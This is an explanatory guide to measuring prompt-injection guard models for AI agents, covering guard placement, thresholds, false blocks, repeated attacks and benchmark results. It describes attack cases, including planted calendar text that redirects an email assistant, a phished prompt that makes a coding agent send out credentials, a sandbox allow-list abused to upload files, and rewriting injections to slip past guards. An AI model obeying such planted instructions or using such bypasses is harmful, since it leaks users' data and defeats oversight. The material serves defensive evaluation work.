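# Evaluating guard models against prompt injection: false blocks, misses, delay and the authority a user's confirmation gives

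## Guard models, prompt injection and what to fix before measuring

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that let it search a mailbox, read a file, query a database or send a message. The model picks a tool, ordinary software runs it, and the resulting text (the tool output) is added to the model's context, the record of everything it has read so far, before the model picks the next step. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text that the model will process, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. One defence is a guard model, a separate classifier or language model that screens what the agent reads or is about to do and flags suspected injections.

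The usual way to test a guard is to collect attacks and harmless texts and count the guard's errors on them. Those counts mean little unless the reader also knows where in the agent the guard sits and what happens when it flags a text.

### An assistant with a mailbox and a calendar

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the example of an assistant that can read and write a user's email and calendar. The user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss. The assistant calls the calendar tool, receives each event's title, time and description, and then calls the email tool.

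But anyone who knows the user's address can send an invitation and write anything in the event's description. Suppose the sender adds a request to email something to an outside address, below an ordinary line about an introductory meeting. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) reproduces a benchmark case with this structure. The request reaches the model in the same block of text as the real appointments. Position alone does not distinguish data from instructions, so the model may well send the email.

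This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never talks to the agent and only leaves text where the agent will find it. The term appears in the subtitle of *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). The attack works on shipped products. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), researchers sent a target a meeting invitation with an instruction in its title. When the target asked Google's Gemini assistant to read out the week's events, the assistant deleted an event from the calendar.

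An attacker might also want to leak confidential mail, write to colleagues in the user's name, or hide an urgent message in a folder nobody opens. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues separate attacks that add an action from attacks that alter one the user requested, such as a reply sent to the right person but containing stolen information. The distinction matters for testing because an altered reply involves no unexpected tool call for a guard to detect.

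### Where the guard sits

A guard can screen the user's input, the tool outputs or the agent's proposed actions.

In the email example, a guard on the user's input checks a request to send a schedule to the boss and correctly passes it. The planted text arrives later, in the calendar invitation, so an input guard can't stop it, however good its detection rate. The user has nothing to gain by attacking such an assistant, since it has only the user's own privileges. Input guards are useful in public chatbots, where the user may be the attacker, and when someone unwittingly pastes in text from a malicious web page.

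A guard on tool outputs screens the calendar listing before it enters the context. This is the obvious place to catch planted text, but the guard must also let through a lot of legitimate text that looks nothing like prose, such as records, lists and one-line confirmations. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) evaluated fifteen released detectors in this position.

A guard on proposed actions receives the tool call that the agent is about to make, usually with the user's request, and checks whether the call follows from the request. In an example from the documentation for OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, the agent proposes a weather lookup and a money transfer, and the check flags the transfer. The advantage of checking actions is that the guard can flag the transfer even when the planted text looked innocent. An email to the boss with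 an altered body is harder to catch, because the user did ask for an email to the boss.

Some products place guards at more than one point. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that runs most commands without asking permission. A probe scans tool outputs before the agent reads them, and a classifier judges the agent's proposed actions before they run. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the tool outputs so that planted text cannot reach the classifier, and accepts that the classifier therefore cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

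Evaluators can easily be wrong about where a guard runs. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry agent platform lists four points at which a guard can scan (user input, tool call, tool response and final output) and warns that a guardrail assigned to an agent overrides the guardrail of the underlying model. If the agent's own guardrail has no control at the tool response, nothing scans the tool response. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails in the company's toolkit for building agents run only for the first agent in a chain. An evaluator should therefore log whether the guard received the text of each test attack, because a miss by a guard that never ran is a setup fault and not evidence about the guard model.

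### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Most guards return a score between 0 and 1. The system compares it with a threshold and flags the input if the score is higher. Many guards ship with a threshold of 0.5; OpenAI's sample configuration uses 0.7. Each input is either injected or benign, and the guard either flags it or does not:

| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it through |
|---|---|---|
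| Injected input | detection (D) | miss (M) |
| Benign input | false block (F) | correct pass (P) |

Each rate is a count divided by its row total. The detection rate is D / (D + M), the miss rate is M / (D + M), and the false-positive rate is F / (F + P).

Results for Anthropic's action classifier can fill the cells, with "dangerous action" in place of "injected input". On 10,000 tool calls from employees' ordinary work, it had a false-positive rate of 0.4%, or about 40 false blocks. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, it missed 5.7%, or 57, and stopped 943. Across the two sets combined, 943 of 983 flags are correct, but that proportion depends on how many attacks the testers included. If one call in 10,000 were an attack, the same rates would produce about 40 false blocks for every detection. Evaluators report the row rates because they don't change with the mix of attacks and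 ordinary calls.

Raising a guard model's threshold reduces false blocks but increases misses. Liu tested PIGuard, a small open classifier, on tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. At the default threshold, PIGuard flagged nearly three quarters of the injected outputs and a fifth of the benign ones. At a threshold high enough that it flagged only 1% of benign outputs, it caught 2.1% of the injections. A vendor could report either result for the same model and data. Changing the threshold does little to fix some errors. For example, PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a message saying only that a password had been updated.

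### Trained classifiers and prompted judges

One of the two main types of guard is a small classifier trained on labelled attacks and harmless texts. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's PromptGuard 2, which comes in versions of 86 million and 22 million parameters, tiny for language models, and scores a passage in under a tenth of a second on a data-centre chip. Such classifiers can process only a limited amount of text at once, often 512 tokens (a few hundred words), so a long document has to go through in pieces. They also tend to score the text without any information about what the user wanted. The first PromptGuard was designed to detect any attempt to redirect an agent, and without that information it raised too many false alarms. Meta narrowed PromptGuard 2 to explicit tricks, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions.

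The other type of guard model is a judge, a general language model with a prompt that tells it what to look for. A judge can take the user's request into account. For example, AlignmentCheck, the companion to PromptGuard 2 in LlamaFirewall, compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's stated goal. Judges typically take seconds where classifiers take milliseconds, and an attacker can manipulate a judge through the text it reads.

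They also make a threshold harder to set. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, prompted two Claude models to find planted instructions in legal contracts and give a confidence with each verdict. The models used only a few confidence values, so no threshold would give a false-positive rate of 1%. Liu got a continuous score from two open models by asking a yes-or-no question and taking the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" at the first word of the reply. Comparing a judge with a classifier at equal false-positive rates requires a similarly fine-grained score.

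### What happens after a flag

A flag has no effect until the system acts on it. The system can drop the content, stop the task, ask the user or do something milder. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* lets a guard function redact a text or request a retry. One step of the defence in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* uses a language model to remove the words that would trigger a tool call and pass on the rest. Anthropic's probe on tool outputs keeps the full text and adds a warning for the agent to read alongside it.

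The password confirmation that PIGuard flagged comes from a task in which the user wants a new password set and a bill paid. If the system drops the message, the agent never learns that the password was changed, and might repeat the change or report a failure. If it stops the task, the bill isn't paid. If it asks the user, the user has to work out why a harmless message was flagged. If it only adds a warning, the agent probably carries on, so the false alarm does almost no harm, but a correct flag also gives less protection because the planted text still reaches the agent.

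Correct flags also have downsides. Dropping the poisoned calendar listing stops the attack but also removes the day's real appointments, so the boss gets no schedule. An attacker who only wanted to cause disruption would still succeed.

Guards on actions commonly refuse a single call and let the agent continue. OpenAI's *Quickstart* makes this the default and offers a setting that halts the run instead. Anthropic's system returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, the system asks the human, or ends the run if no human is available. A false block then usually leads to just one retry, but a hijacked agent also gets a few more attempts before anyone looks.

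Asking the user to confirm an action gives the decision to a person who may be tired or in a hurry. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count overloaded people approving unsafe actions as a separate risk. An approval can also lead to authority escalation, where the agent is able to do more than the user meant to allow.

### Defences that do not depend on spotting the attack

Two other kinds of defence are alternatives to guards, though they are often used together. Developers can train the agent's own model to ignore instructions that appear in data, or restrict by design what untrusted data can influence. In the plan-then-execute pattern, for example, the assistant commits to reading today's events and emailing the boss before it opens the calendar. Planted text cannot add another email to that plan, though it can still corrupt the body of the one the user asked for. The developer Simon Willison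 is unconvinced by any protection that relies on AI, because such protections are non-deterministic. Liu, who has measured guards extensively, treats them as filters to combine with design restrictions.

### What to fix before measuring

Evaluators should write down six things before running the first test, because changing any of them later can change the result more than swapping one guard for another.

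1. What the attacker controls. For the email assistant this might be the text, images and attachments of incoming mail and invitations, but not the user's request, the agent or the guard. It should also say whether the attacker can adapt to the guard. Liu used fixed attacks from public benchmarks, and for that reason calls the measured detection rates upper bounds.

2. Where the guard sits and in what form the text reaches it. Sheltron, a small classifier built for agents, accepts a label for the source of each text. When Liu labelled tool outputs as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false-positive rate on a simulated customer-service benchmark fell from 85.6% to 4.4%.

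3. What follows a flag, and what follows a breakdown of the guard itself. If an OpenAI guardrail fails to run, because of a mistyped model name for example, the default is to carry on as if it had found nothing; a strict mode raises an error instead. A test harness with a silently broken guard will report no false blocks at all.

4. The threshold, and the data used to choose it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) follows a sound procedure here: it picks each model's threshold on a separate validation set and holds it fixed for every later test.

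5. The versions of the guard, the agent's model and the benchmark. Newer is not reliably better. On 683 commercial contracts, Heimann and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 0.59% for the first version of ProtectAI's open classifier and 60.61% for the second. Liu found a gap in the same direction on AgentDojo's tool outputs, 3.5% against 30.1%.

6. The unit counted: a passage of text, a tool output, a task or a whole session. Heimann and colleagues count a contract as flagged if any one of its chunks passes the threshold, and Chennabasappa and colleagues count an agent's entire run as flagged if either of their guards fires once. The more chances a unit contains, the higher its rate. ProtectAI's second version flagged 30.1% of benign tool outputs in Liu's test, but its blocked-task rate, the share of legitimate tasks with at least one such flag, was 69.1%.

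## Why a high detection rate does not show that an agent is safe

Suppose a vendor has settled all six points and reports that its guard detects 95% of injected tool outputs. The owner of the email assistant wants to know how likely an attacker is to get confidential mail out. The detection rate measures only how often the guard catches an injection, and after it misses an injected invitation, several more things have to happen before an email leaks.

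### From a miss to harm

Take one planted calendar invitation that has reached the guard, and assume that the system drops whatever the guard flags. The invitation does harm only if the guard misses it, the agent follows it, the system permits the resulting action, and the action causes damage. The probability of harm from one attempt is the product of four probabilities:

P(harm) = P(miss) × P(follow | miss) × P(permit | miss, follow) × P(damage | miss, follow, permit)

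The vertical bar means "given", so the second factor is the chance that the agent follows the injection given that the guard missed it. The detection rate is 1 − P(miss), so it does not measure the other three factors.

An assistant whose guard detects fewer injections can still be safer. In a hypothetical example, one assistant's guard has a 95% detection rate, so it misses 5% of injections. The agent follows 40% of the missed injections, the system permits half of the resulting actions, and 80% of the permitted actions do damage. The chance of harm per attempt is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.8%. A second assistant's guard has an 80% detection rate, so it misses 20%, but its agent follows only 1% of those. If the other factors are the same, the chance of harm per attempt is 0.08%, a tenth of the first assistant's.

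If the system only adds a warning to flagged text, flagged injections can do harm too, and the formula needs another term for them. The second factor covers only the attacks that the guard missed, which may be more or less effective than attacks in general. An evaluator who measures the guard on one set of attacks and the agent on another, then multiplies the two rates, assumes that missed attacks are as effective as attacks in general.

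### Attackers can try again

An attacker can send more than one malicious invitation. If a guard catches 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it catches all 20 out of 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%. With 100 attempts, that chance rises to 99.4%. A guard with a 99% detection rate does better, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts still has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it.

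These figures overstate the chance of harm because an attack that gets past the guard can still fail. The first assistant above has a 0.8% chance of harm per attempt, so the chance of at least one harmful success is 15% over 20 independent attempts and 55% over 100.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so if it catches an invitation once, it will catch every identical copy, and sending more copies leaves the attacker's chance at 5%. Reworded versions of one invitation share much of what the guard reacts to, so the chance that at least one gets through falls between the chance for identical copies and the chance for independent attempts. If each of 20 attempts has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does can be anything from 5%, when they all pass or fail together, to 100%, when exactly one always passes.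 An attacker who learns from each blocked attempt raises the chance that a later attempt gets through above 5%.

The defender can lower the attacker's chance of success by limiting attempts. If the system blocks a sender after three flags, the attacker needs a miss in the first three attempts, which has a probability of 14% instead of 64%.

Published attack success rates can differ greatly from what the independence formula predicts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 had a success rate of roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts on Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. An older model did much worse on a Gray Swan benchmark, with attack success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better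 than rivals*.

Anthropic has since stopped using the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models were scoring near the maximum. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark called Indirect Prompt Injection. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a public competition. The attacks were chosen because they worked on several models. The last column below applies the independence formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, to each one-attempt rate p and number of attempts k.

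| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | about 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
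| GPT-5.6 Sol, Indirect Prompt Injection | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

The measured figures are all lower than the formula gives, although rounding could explain the gap for Opus 4.7 (a true rate of 0.05% would give 5%). The figures are probably lower because scenarios differ in difficulty. The attack succeeds within a few attempts in the easy ones, and further attempts go into scenarios where it almost never works. In an extreme case from another of Anthropic's tests of Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios, and 0.54% of the attempts succeeded. All of those successes, about 15, came in a single scenario, where the attacker's chance per attempt was about 7.5%.

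These rates mostly describe the agent rather than a guard. For the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards, and ran other companies' models through public services that may have had safeguards of their own. The attacks were fixed in advance, which favours the defender. But in the computer-use test, the attacker could practise on the same scenarios used for scoring, which few real attackers can do.

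Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) claims that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies in mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how attackers' success rate rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks, and Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. A buyer comparing vendors may therefore have only a one-attempt figure, and cannot tell from it whether the risk is spread across many scenarios or concentrated in one.

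### Which attacks get through

Detection rates also count every attack text equally, including texts that would never have worked. Suppose an evaluator has 100 attack texts and runs each one on the agent with no guard. Only 10 work. The guard then catches 95 of the 100, but the 5 it misses are all among the 10 that work. Its detection rate is 95%, and it stops only half of the working attacks:

share of working attacks stopped = 1 − P(miss) × P(work | miss) / P(work) = 1 − 0.05 × 1 / 0.10 = 50%

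Suppose a guard detects 95 of 100 injected texts, and only five of the 100 would have worked on the agent. The guard stopped every working attack if the five texts it missed would have failed anyway, but it stopped none if those five were the ones that worked. Its detection rate is 95% in both cases.

A guard could catch mostly attacks that would have failed anyway, or mostly attacks that would have worked. Public attack collections contain many old tricks that no longer work on current models. A guard trained on similar material will catch those easily, which raises its detection rate without protecting anyone. But the blunt commands that work best on an agent may also be easy for a guard to detect. Finding out which effect is larger requires running the missed attacks against the agent.

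In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three small classifiers: the second version of ProtectAI's classifier and both sizes of PromptGuard 2. The test set had 210 injections, each appended to an email or table. Some inserted scams or misinformation, and others tried to change the form of the model's answer, for example to emoji, another language or an encoding. Biswas set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary benign prompts.

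Each document, with its injection, then went to two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, with a request to summarise it and no other defence. Where possible a program checked whether the attack had worked, for instance by looking for a scam link or text that could be decoded. For the remaining categories a separate language model judged the reply. Biswas also ran the documents without injections, to subtract any cases where the model showed the behaviour on its own. Overall, 41% of the injections worked on the larger model and 43% on the smaller. The results for the larger model, with the miss rates worked out from the counts for each type of attack, were:

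| Guard | Injections missed | Success rate among missed | Success rate among caught | Working attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, second version | 68% | 38% | 46% | 64% |
| PromptGuard 2, 86 million parameters | 56% | 44% | 37% | 60% |
| PromptGuard 2, 22 million parameters | 95% | 42% | 27% | 97% |

The first and last columns of figures are close, so the bad case in the worked example didn't occur here, and the plain miss rate was a fair guide to the share of working attacks that got through. But the guards also did no better on working attacks than on ones that would have failed, which Biswas describes as a lack of selective protection. The evidence for this is thin in places. The smallest guard caught only 11 injections, and the 95% interval for their success rate runs from 0 to 55%. A test of this size could easily fail to show a moderate difference in success rate between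 missed and caught attacks.

The test also measures only the first two factors. The two models wrote summaries and had no tools, so there was no action for a system to permit or refuse. Depending on the guard, between 25% and 40% of all the injections got past it and were obeyed by the larger model. That share, the product of the two factors, depends heavily on the mix of attacks. Requests to answer in emoji worked every time on both models, while reversed text and ciphers, tested on a smaller sample of the injections, worked less than a tenth of the time. An evaluator could therefore change the overall success rate a good deal just by changing the proportions of these attacks.

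### Misses that do nothing

A high miss rate does not show that an agent is unsafe either. ProtectAI's classifier missed 143 of the 210 injections in that test, but about 89 of those had no effect on the larger model, which is small by current standards and had no other protection. Stronger agents resist far more injections. Opus 5, running without a guard, resisted 99.8% of single attempts on Gray Swan's newer benchmark, so even with a guard that missed every attack, 0.2% of those attempts would succeed.

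An agent's resistance to prompt injection can change when its owner swaps the model or gives it a different kind of work. In Anthropic's coding tests without safeguards or extended thinking, 17.44% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against its successor. Against Claude Mythos 5, 0.45% of attempts succeeded in coding and 29.7% in browser use. The attacks and the number of attempts differed between those two settings, so the size of the gap is only a rough indication. Someone who accepts a guard that misses injections because the agent ignores them needs figures for that model doing that kind of work, and new figures after an upgrade.

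Permissions can also make a miss harmless, and they work even when the guard has nothing to detect. In a February 2026 test, a researcher at Anthropic phished a colleague into pasting a prompt into the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the real user, so a classifier comparing the action with the user's request would have found no mismatch. Anthropic concluded that only limits on outgoing traffic and file access could have stopped the leak. With those limits in place, the third factor is close to zero, so even a 96% follow rate would cause almost no damage.

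Evaluators should test such limits by attempting the harmful outcome, because a list of permissions can be misleading. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, ran its code in a sandbox that could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting any request without the session's own credentials.

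### What a guard adds as one layer

Guards are still useful. A guard that lowers the first factor makes every attack that depends on planted text less likely to succeed, so the attacker needs more attempts, and each one gives the defender another chance to notice. Anthropic gives a further reason to inspect tool outputs as they arrive. Once an injection has caused an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised call, so a later review may find nothing wrong.

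The most direct evidence for a guard comes from running the same attacks on the same agent with the guard on and off, and comparing how often they succeed. On a browser agent running Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% with the model alone, 7.6% with its older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The older safeguards stopped about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the improved ones stopped about four in five. A buyer can act on these results without knowing the detection rate of either set of safeguards.

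The Opus 5 system card makes the same comparison for Anthropic's probes on tool outputs. In coding tests against Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, the probes cut the share of successful attempts by 70%, from 7.03% to 2.09%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 48 attempts on average to succeed once, instead of 14. But the attacker had 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and the number of scenarios with at least one success fell by only about a third, from 23 to 15. The probes helped less in computer use, where the share of successful attempts fell from 7.14% to 5.11%. The number of scenarios with at least one success went from 7 to 8 out of 14, a difference that could easily be noise. How much a guard adds therefore depends on the setting and on how many attempts the attacker can make.

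A guard can also force attackers to write weaker attacks. Biswas had a language model rewrite 91 injections as innocuous prose and, for each guard, kept the version it scored lowest. The larger PromptGuard 2 missed 98.9% of these rewritten injections, but only 15.4% of them worked on the smaller Qwen model, compared with 38.5% of the originals. The bland wording that got them past the guard also made the model less likely to follow them.

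This protection is fragile, because the rewriter used only the guard's score. The guard missed 59.3% of these injections before they were rewritten. If it missed working attacks at the same rate as the others, about 23% of the originals would have passed the guard and worked, so this attacker would have done better not to rewrite them. An attacker who also tested each rewrite on a similar model could discard those that no longer worked.

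A second guard helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. In Anthropic's browser tests, attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 with extended thinking and no safeguards. With auto mode's probes and action classifier both running, they succeeded only once, a rate of 0.08%. Against Opus 5, they had no successes in 129 scenarios. This is strong evidence for the combination, although the true rate for Opus 5 could still be about 2% of scenarios.

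Anthropic says the two layers fail independently because one screens incoming data and the other screens outgoing actions. That design makes independence plausible but doesn't prove it. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, the pair misses 1% when the errors are independent and 10% when both layers miss the same attacks. An injection that disguises a theft as a normal part of the user's task might get past both. The browser results cover only the two layers together, so they can't show whether the layers fail independently. Running the same attacks against each layer alone and then against both together could show this.

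The extra work a guard creates matters more to some attackers than to others. Someone targeting one company by email has to write new messages and risks being blocked, so a guard that doubles the number of attempts needed may be an obstacle, provided somebody acts on the flags. Someone who plants text on a public web page does the work once, however many agents read it. If 10,000 agents read the page and a guard cuts the success rate from 1% to 0.1%, the number of victims falls from 100 to 10. Sparing 90 victims is a large benefit, but it gives the attacker little reason to stop.

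## Measuring false blocks on an agent's ordinary work

A guard's false blocks disrupt ordinary work even when nobody is attacking. Vendors tend to measure false blocks on harmless prompts or web pages, but most of what an agent's guard screens is records, lists and short confirmations. Liu found that the second version of ProtectAI's classifier flagged 0.5% of educational web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 66.9% of those from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve the customers of a simulated retailer and airline.

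### Replaying known-correct tool calls

The benign test set should therefore come from the agent's own tools. Liu ran the tool calls with no language model, which avoided two problems with running the agent and saving everything it reads. Someone has to check each saved text for injections, and because a language model may take a different path on every run, two guards can be tested on different texts.

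*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists tool calls that solve each of its 97 tasks, so that testers can place attacks in text the agent would read. Liu ran these calls in the benchmark's normal environment and saved each output exactly as the agent would receive it. This produced 339 outputs, all benign because no attacker had written anything in the environment. The same procedure on τ-bench's 675 tasks produced 1,533 outputs.

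To get injected outputs, Liu planted attack text in the environment, ran the same calls again and compared each output with its clean counterpart, a method Liu calls differential replay. Outputs that differ count as injected, and the rest as benign. In the email example, a planted invitation changes the calendar listing but not the confirmation that an email was sent.

Searching tool outputs for the attack string misses some attacks because AgentDojo converts the outputs to YAML, a text format for structured records. The conversion breaks long passages into new lines and changes some characters, so the planted text no longer matches the original string, though a model can still read it. In Liu's first attempt, the search labelled every output carrying one multi-line attack as benign. If a guard had correctly flagged those outputs, the flags would have been counted as false blocks.

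For the email assistant, the whole procedure would be:

1. Write a set of ordinary tasks and, for each one, the tool calls that complete it correctly.
2. Build a test mailbox and calendar containing only text that the tester has written or checked. Fix the clock and any generated identifiers, because a new timestamp would make two outputs differ.
3. Run the calls and save each output in the form in which the guard receives it. The share that the guard flags is its false-positive rate.
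4. Restore the starting state, plant attack text where an outsider could write it, and run the same calls.
5. Label each output that differs from its clean counterpart as injected, and keep those outputs for measuring detection.

The false-positive rate should come from step 3, not from the outputs that stayed the same in step 4. In Liu's AgentDojo data, 195 of the 339 outputs never changed because planted text didn't reach them. PIGuard flagged 20.0% of those but 29.5% of the full clean set, so it flagged about 42% of the other 144 when they contained no attack. It flagged 73% of those 144 when they contained planted text. Much of PIGuard's apparent detection may therefore have been unrelated to the attacks.

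Replaying the listed calls doesn't test everything the guard screens in real use, because those calls follow an ideal path. A real agent also opens the wrong email, repeats searches and gets error messages. Hand-checking a sample of the agent's real logs would cover some of this.

### From flagged outputs to blocked tasks

A user cares about whether the task gets done, and one false block can be enough to stop it. Let f be the false-positive rate and k the number of outputs that the guard screens during a task. As with repeated attacks, if the outputs are independent, all k pass with probability (1 − f)^k, so:

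blocked-task rate = 1 − (1 − f)^k

A guard model with a false-positive rate of 1% per output blocks 26% of tasks with 30 outputs (1 − 0.99^30) and 63% of tasks with 100. To block fewer than 5% of tasks with 30 outputs, its false-positive rate has to be below about 0.17%.

Liu also counted the tasks in which a guard flagged at least one benign output, so we can check the formula. The predictions below use AgentDojo's average of about 3.5 outputs per task (339/97).

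| Guard | AgentDojo: outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, predicted | Tasks blocked, measured | τ-bench: outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, first version | 3.5% | 12% | 12.4% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| ProtectAI, second version | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| PromptGuard, first version | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% |
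| Sheltron | 10.6% | 32% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 21% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| PromptGuard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.6% | 2% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

The formula works well for the second version of ProtectAI's classifier but overestimates the share of tasks PIGuard blocks by 11 percentage points, because PIGuard's false alarms cluster within tasks. Converting the rates back to counts gives 102 false alarms in 67 tasks for ProtectAI's classifier, 100 in 58 for PIGuard, and 108 in only 52 for the first PromptGuard. If the format of a bank's transaction list triggers a guard, a task that reads the list three times gets three false alarms but counts as one blocked task.

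Differences in task length also make the formula overestimate the share of tasks blocked. Debenedetti and colleagues included tasks that need up to 18 calls and many that need only one or two. At a false-positive rate of 30%, a task with one output has a 30% chance of being blocked, and a task with six has an 88% chance. The average is 59%, but the formula gives 71% for the mean of 3.5 outputs. Uneven length can't explain the difference between PIGuard and ProtectAI's classifier, though, because both guards screened the same tasks. The formula is good enough for rough planning, but an evaluator who has the replayed outputs should count the blocked tasks instead.

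Five of the fifteen guards flagged less than 1% of outputs on both benchmarks, so a high false-positive rate isn't inevitable. JasperLS, a 2023 classifier, flagged 78.5% on AgentDojo and 93.1% on τ-bench. Guards with high rates on one benchmark tended to have high rates on the other. The rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. A published rate from someone else's agent is therefore useful for making a shortlist, but it shouldn't replace a test on your own agent, because there are clear exceptions to the pattern, such as Prismor and the first PromptGuard.

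A guard that flags none of n independent outputs could still have a true false-positive rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Horizon-Labs flagged none on AgentDojo, so its true rate there could be as high as 0.9%, which would block nearly a quarter of tasks with 30 outputs. On τ-bench's larger set, it flagged 0.7% of outputs, which would block about 19% of such tasks.

### Running the agent itself

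Liu's count of blocked tasks suits a system that drops flagged outputs or stops the task. A system that only adds a warning would lose fewer tasks, and even when a system drops an output, the agent may not have needed it. The direct test is to run the agent on ordinary tasks with and without the guard and compare how many it completes. Debenedetti and colleagues did this with a ProtectAI classifier, aborting the task at the first flag. They concluded that the classifier had too many false positives and significantly reduced the agent's usefulness.

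Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *AgentDyn*. They argue that AgentDojo is too easy for guards because its data rarely contains legitimate instructions, whereas real tool outputs contain many. A checkout page, for example, may ask the customer to log in first. Each of AgentDyn's 60 tasks requires the agent to read at least one such helpful instruction. With no attack, an agent running GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks without a guard, none with ProtectAI's second version, 10% with PIGuard and 60% with the larger PromptGuard 2. The four extra tasks completed with PromptGuard 2 are probably noise.

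Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to the two guards' inability to tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. That may be right, but the tasks are also longer, averaging 7.1 steps against 3.5 in AgentDojo, and length alone could account for most of the drop. If each step returns one output and the guards have the same false-positive rates as on AgentDojo, each guard would block about 92% of tasks. An agent that completes 53% of tasks without a guard would then complete about 4%. Running the same tasks without the helpful instructions would show how much the instructions matter.

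### Changing the format of the text

Much of what PIGuard flags contains no instructions. It flagged 24.6% of passages from README files, which introduce software projects and are full of tables, badges and links. After Liu stripped the markup, PIGuard flagged 5.6%. The rate for ProtectAI's second version fell from 9.8% to 4.2% on the same passages.

Field names in tool outputs have a similar effect. When Liu removed them so that PIGuard received only the values, its false-positive rate on the 195 unchanged AgentDojo outputs fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still detected about as many injections at the default threshold. Labelling each text as a tool result cut Sheltron's false-positive rate on AgentDojo from 28.6% to 10.6%, a smaller drop than on τ-bench. But when Liu also gave Sheltron the user's request, the rate more than doubled on AgentDojo, to 26.0%, and rose from 4.4% to 69.7% on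 τ-bench. Sheltron's documentation does not describe including the request as a supported use.

These changes take almost no effort, so they are worth trying, but they don't turn a poor guard into a good one. At a threshold that flags 1% of benign outputs, PIGuard without field names caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections, and ProtectAI's second version caught 13.2%. Sheltron's detection rate at that threshold fell from 30.3% to 20.1% when it had the correct label. Reformatting generally lowers the scores of harmless outputs, but some still score as high as the attacks.

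Cleaning up text for the guard alone also creates a security risk. If the agent then reads the original, an attacker can plant instructions in the part the guard never receives.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Replayed tasks may contain few hard-benign inputs, which are harmless texts that look like attacks, though an office that handles security reports will have plenty. *InjecGuard* (2024) provides an early test set of harmless sentences containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore". Some guards had learned to treat those words alone as a sign of an attack. *CAPTURE* (2025) places such words in requests that suit a particular application, but a language model helped write its set, and people may phrase their requests differently.

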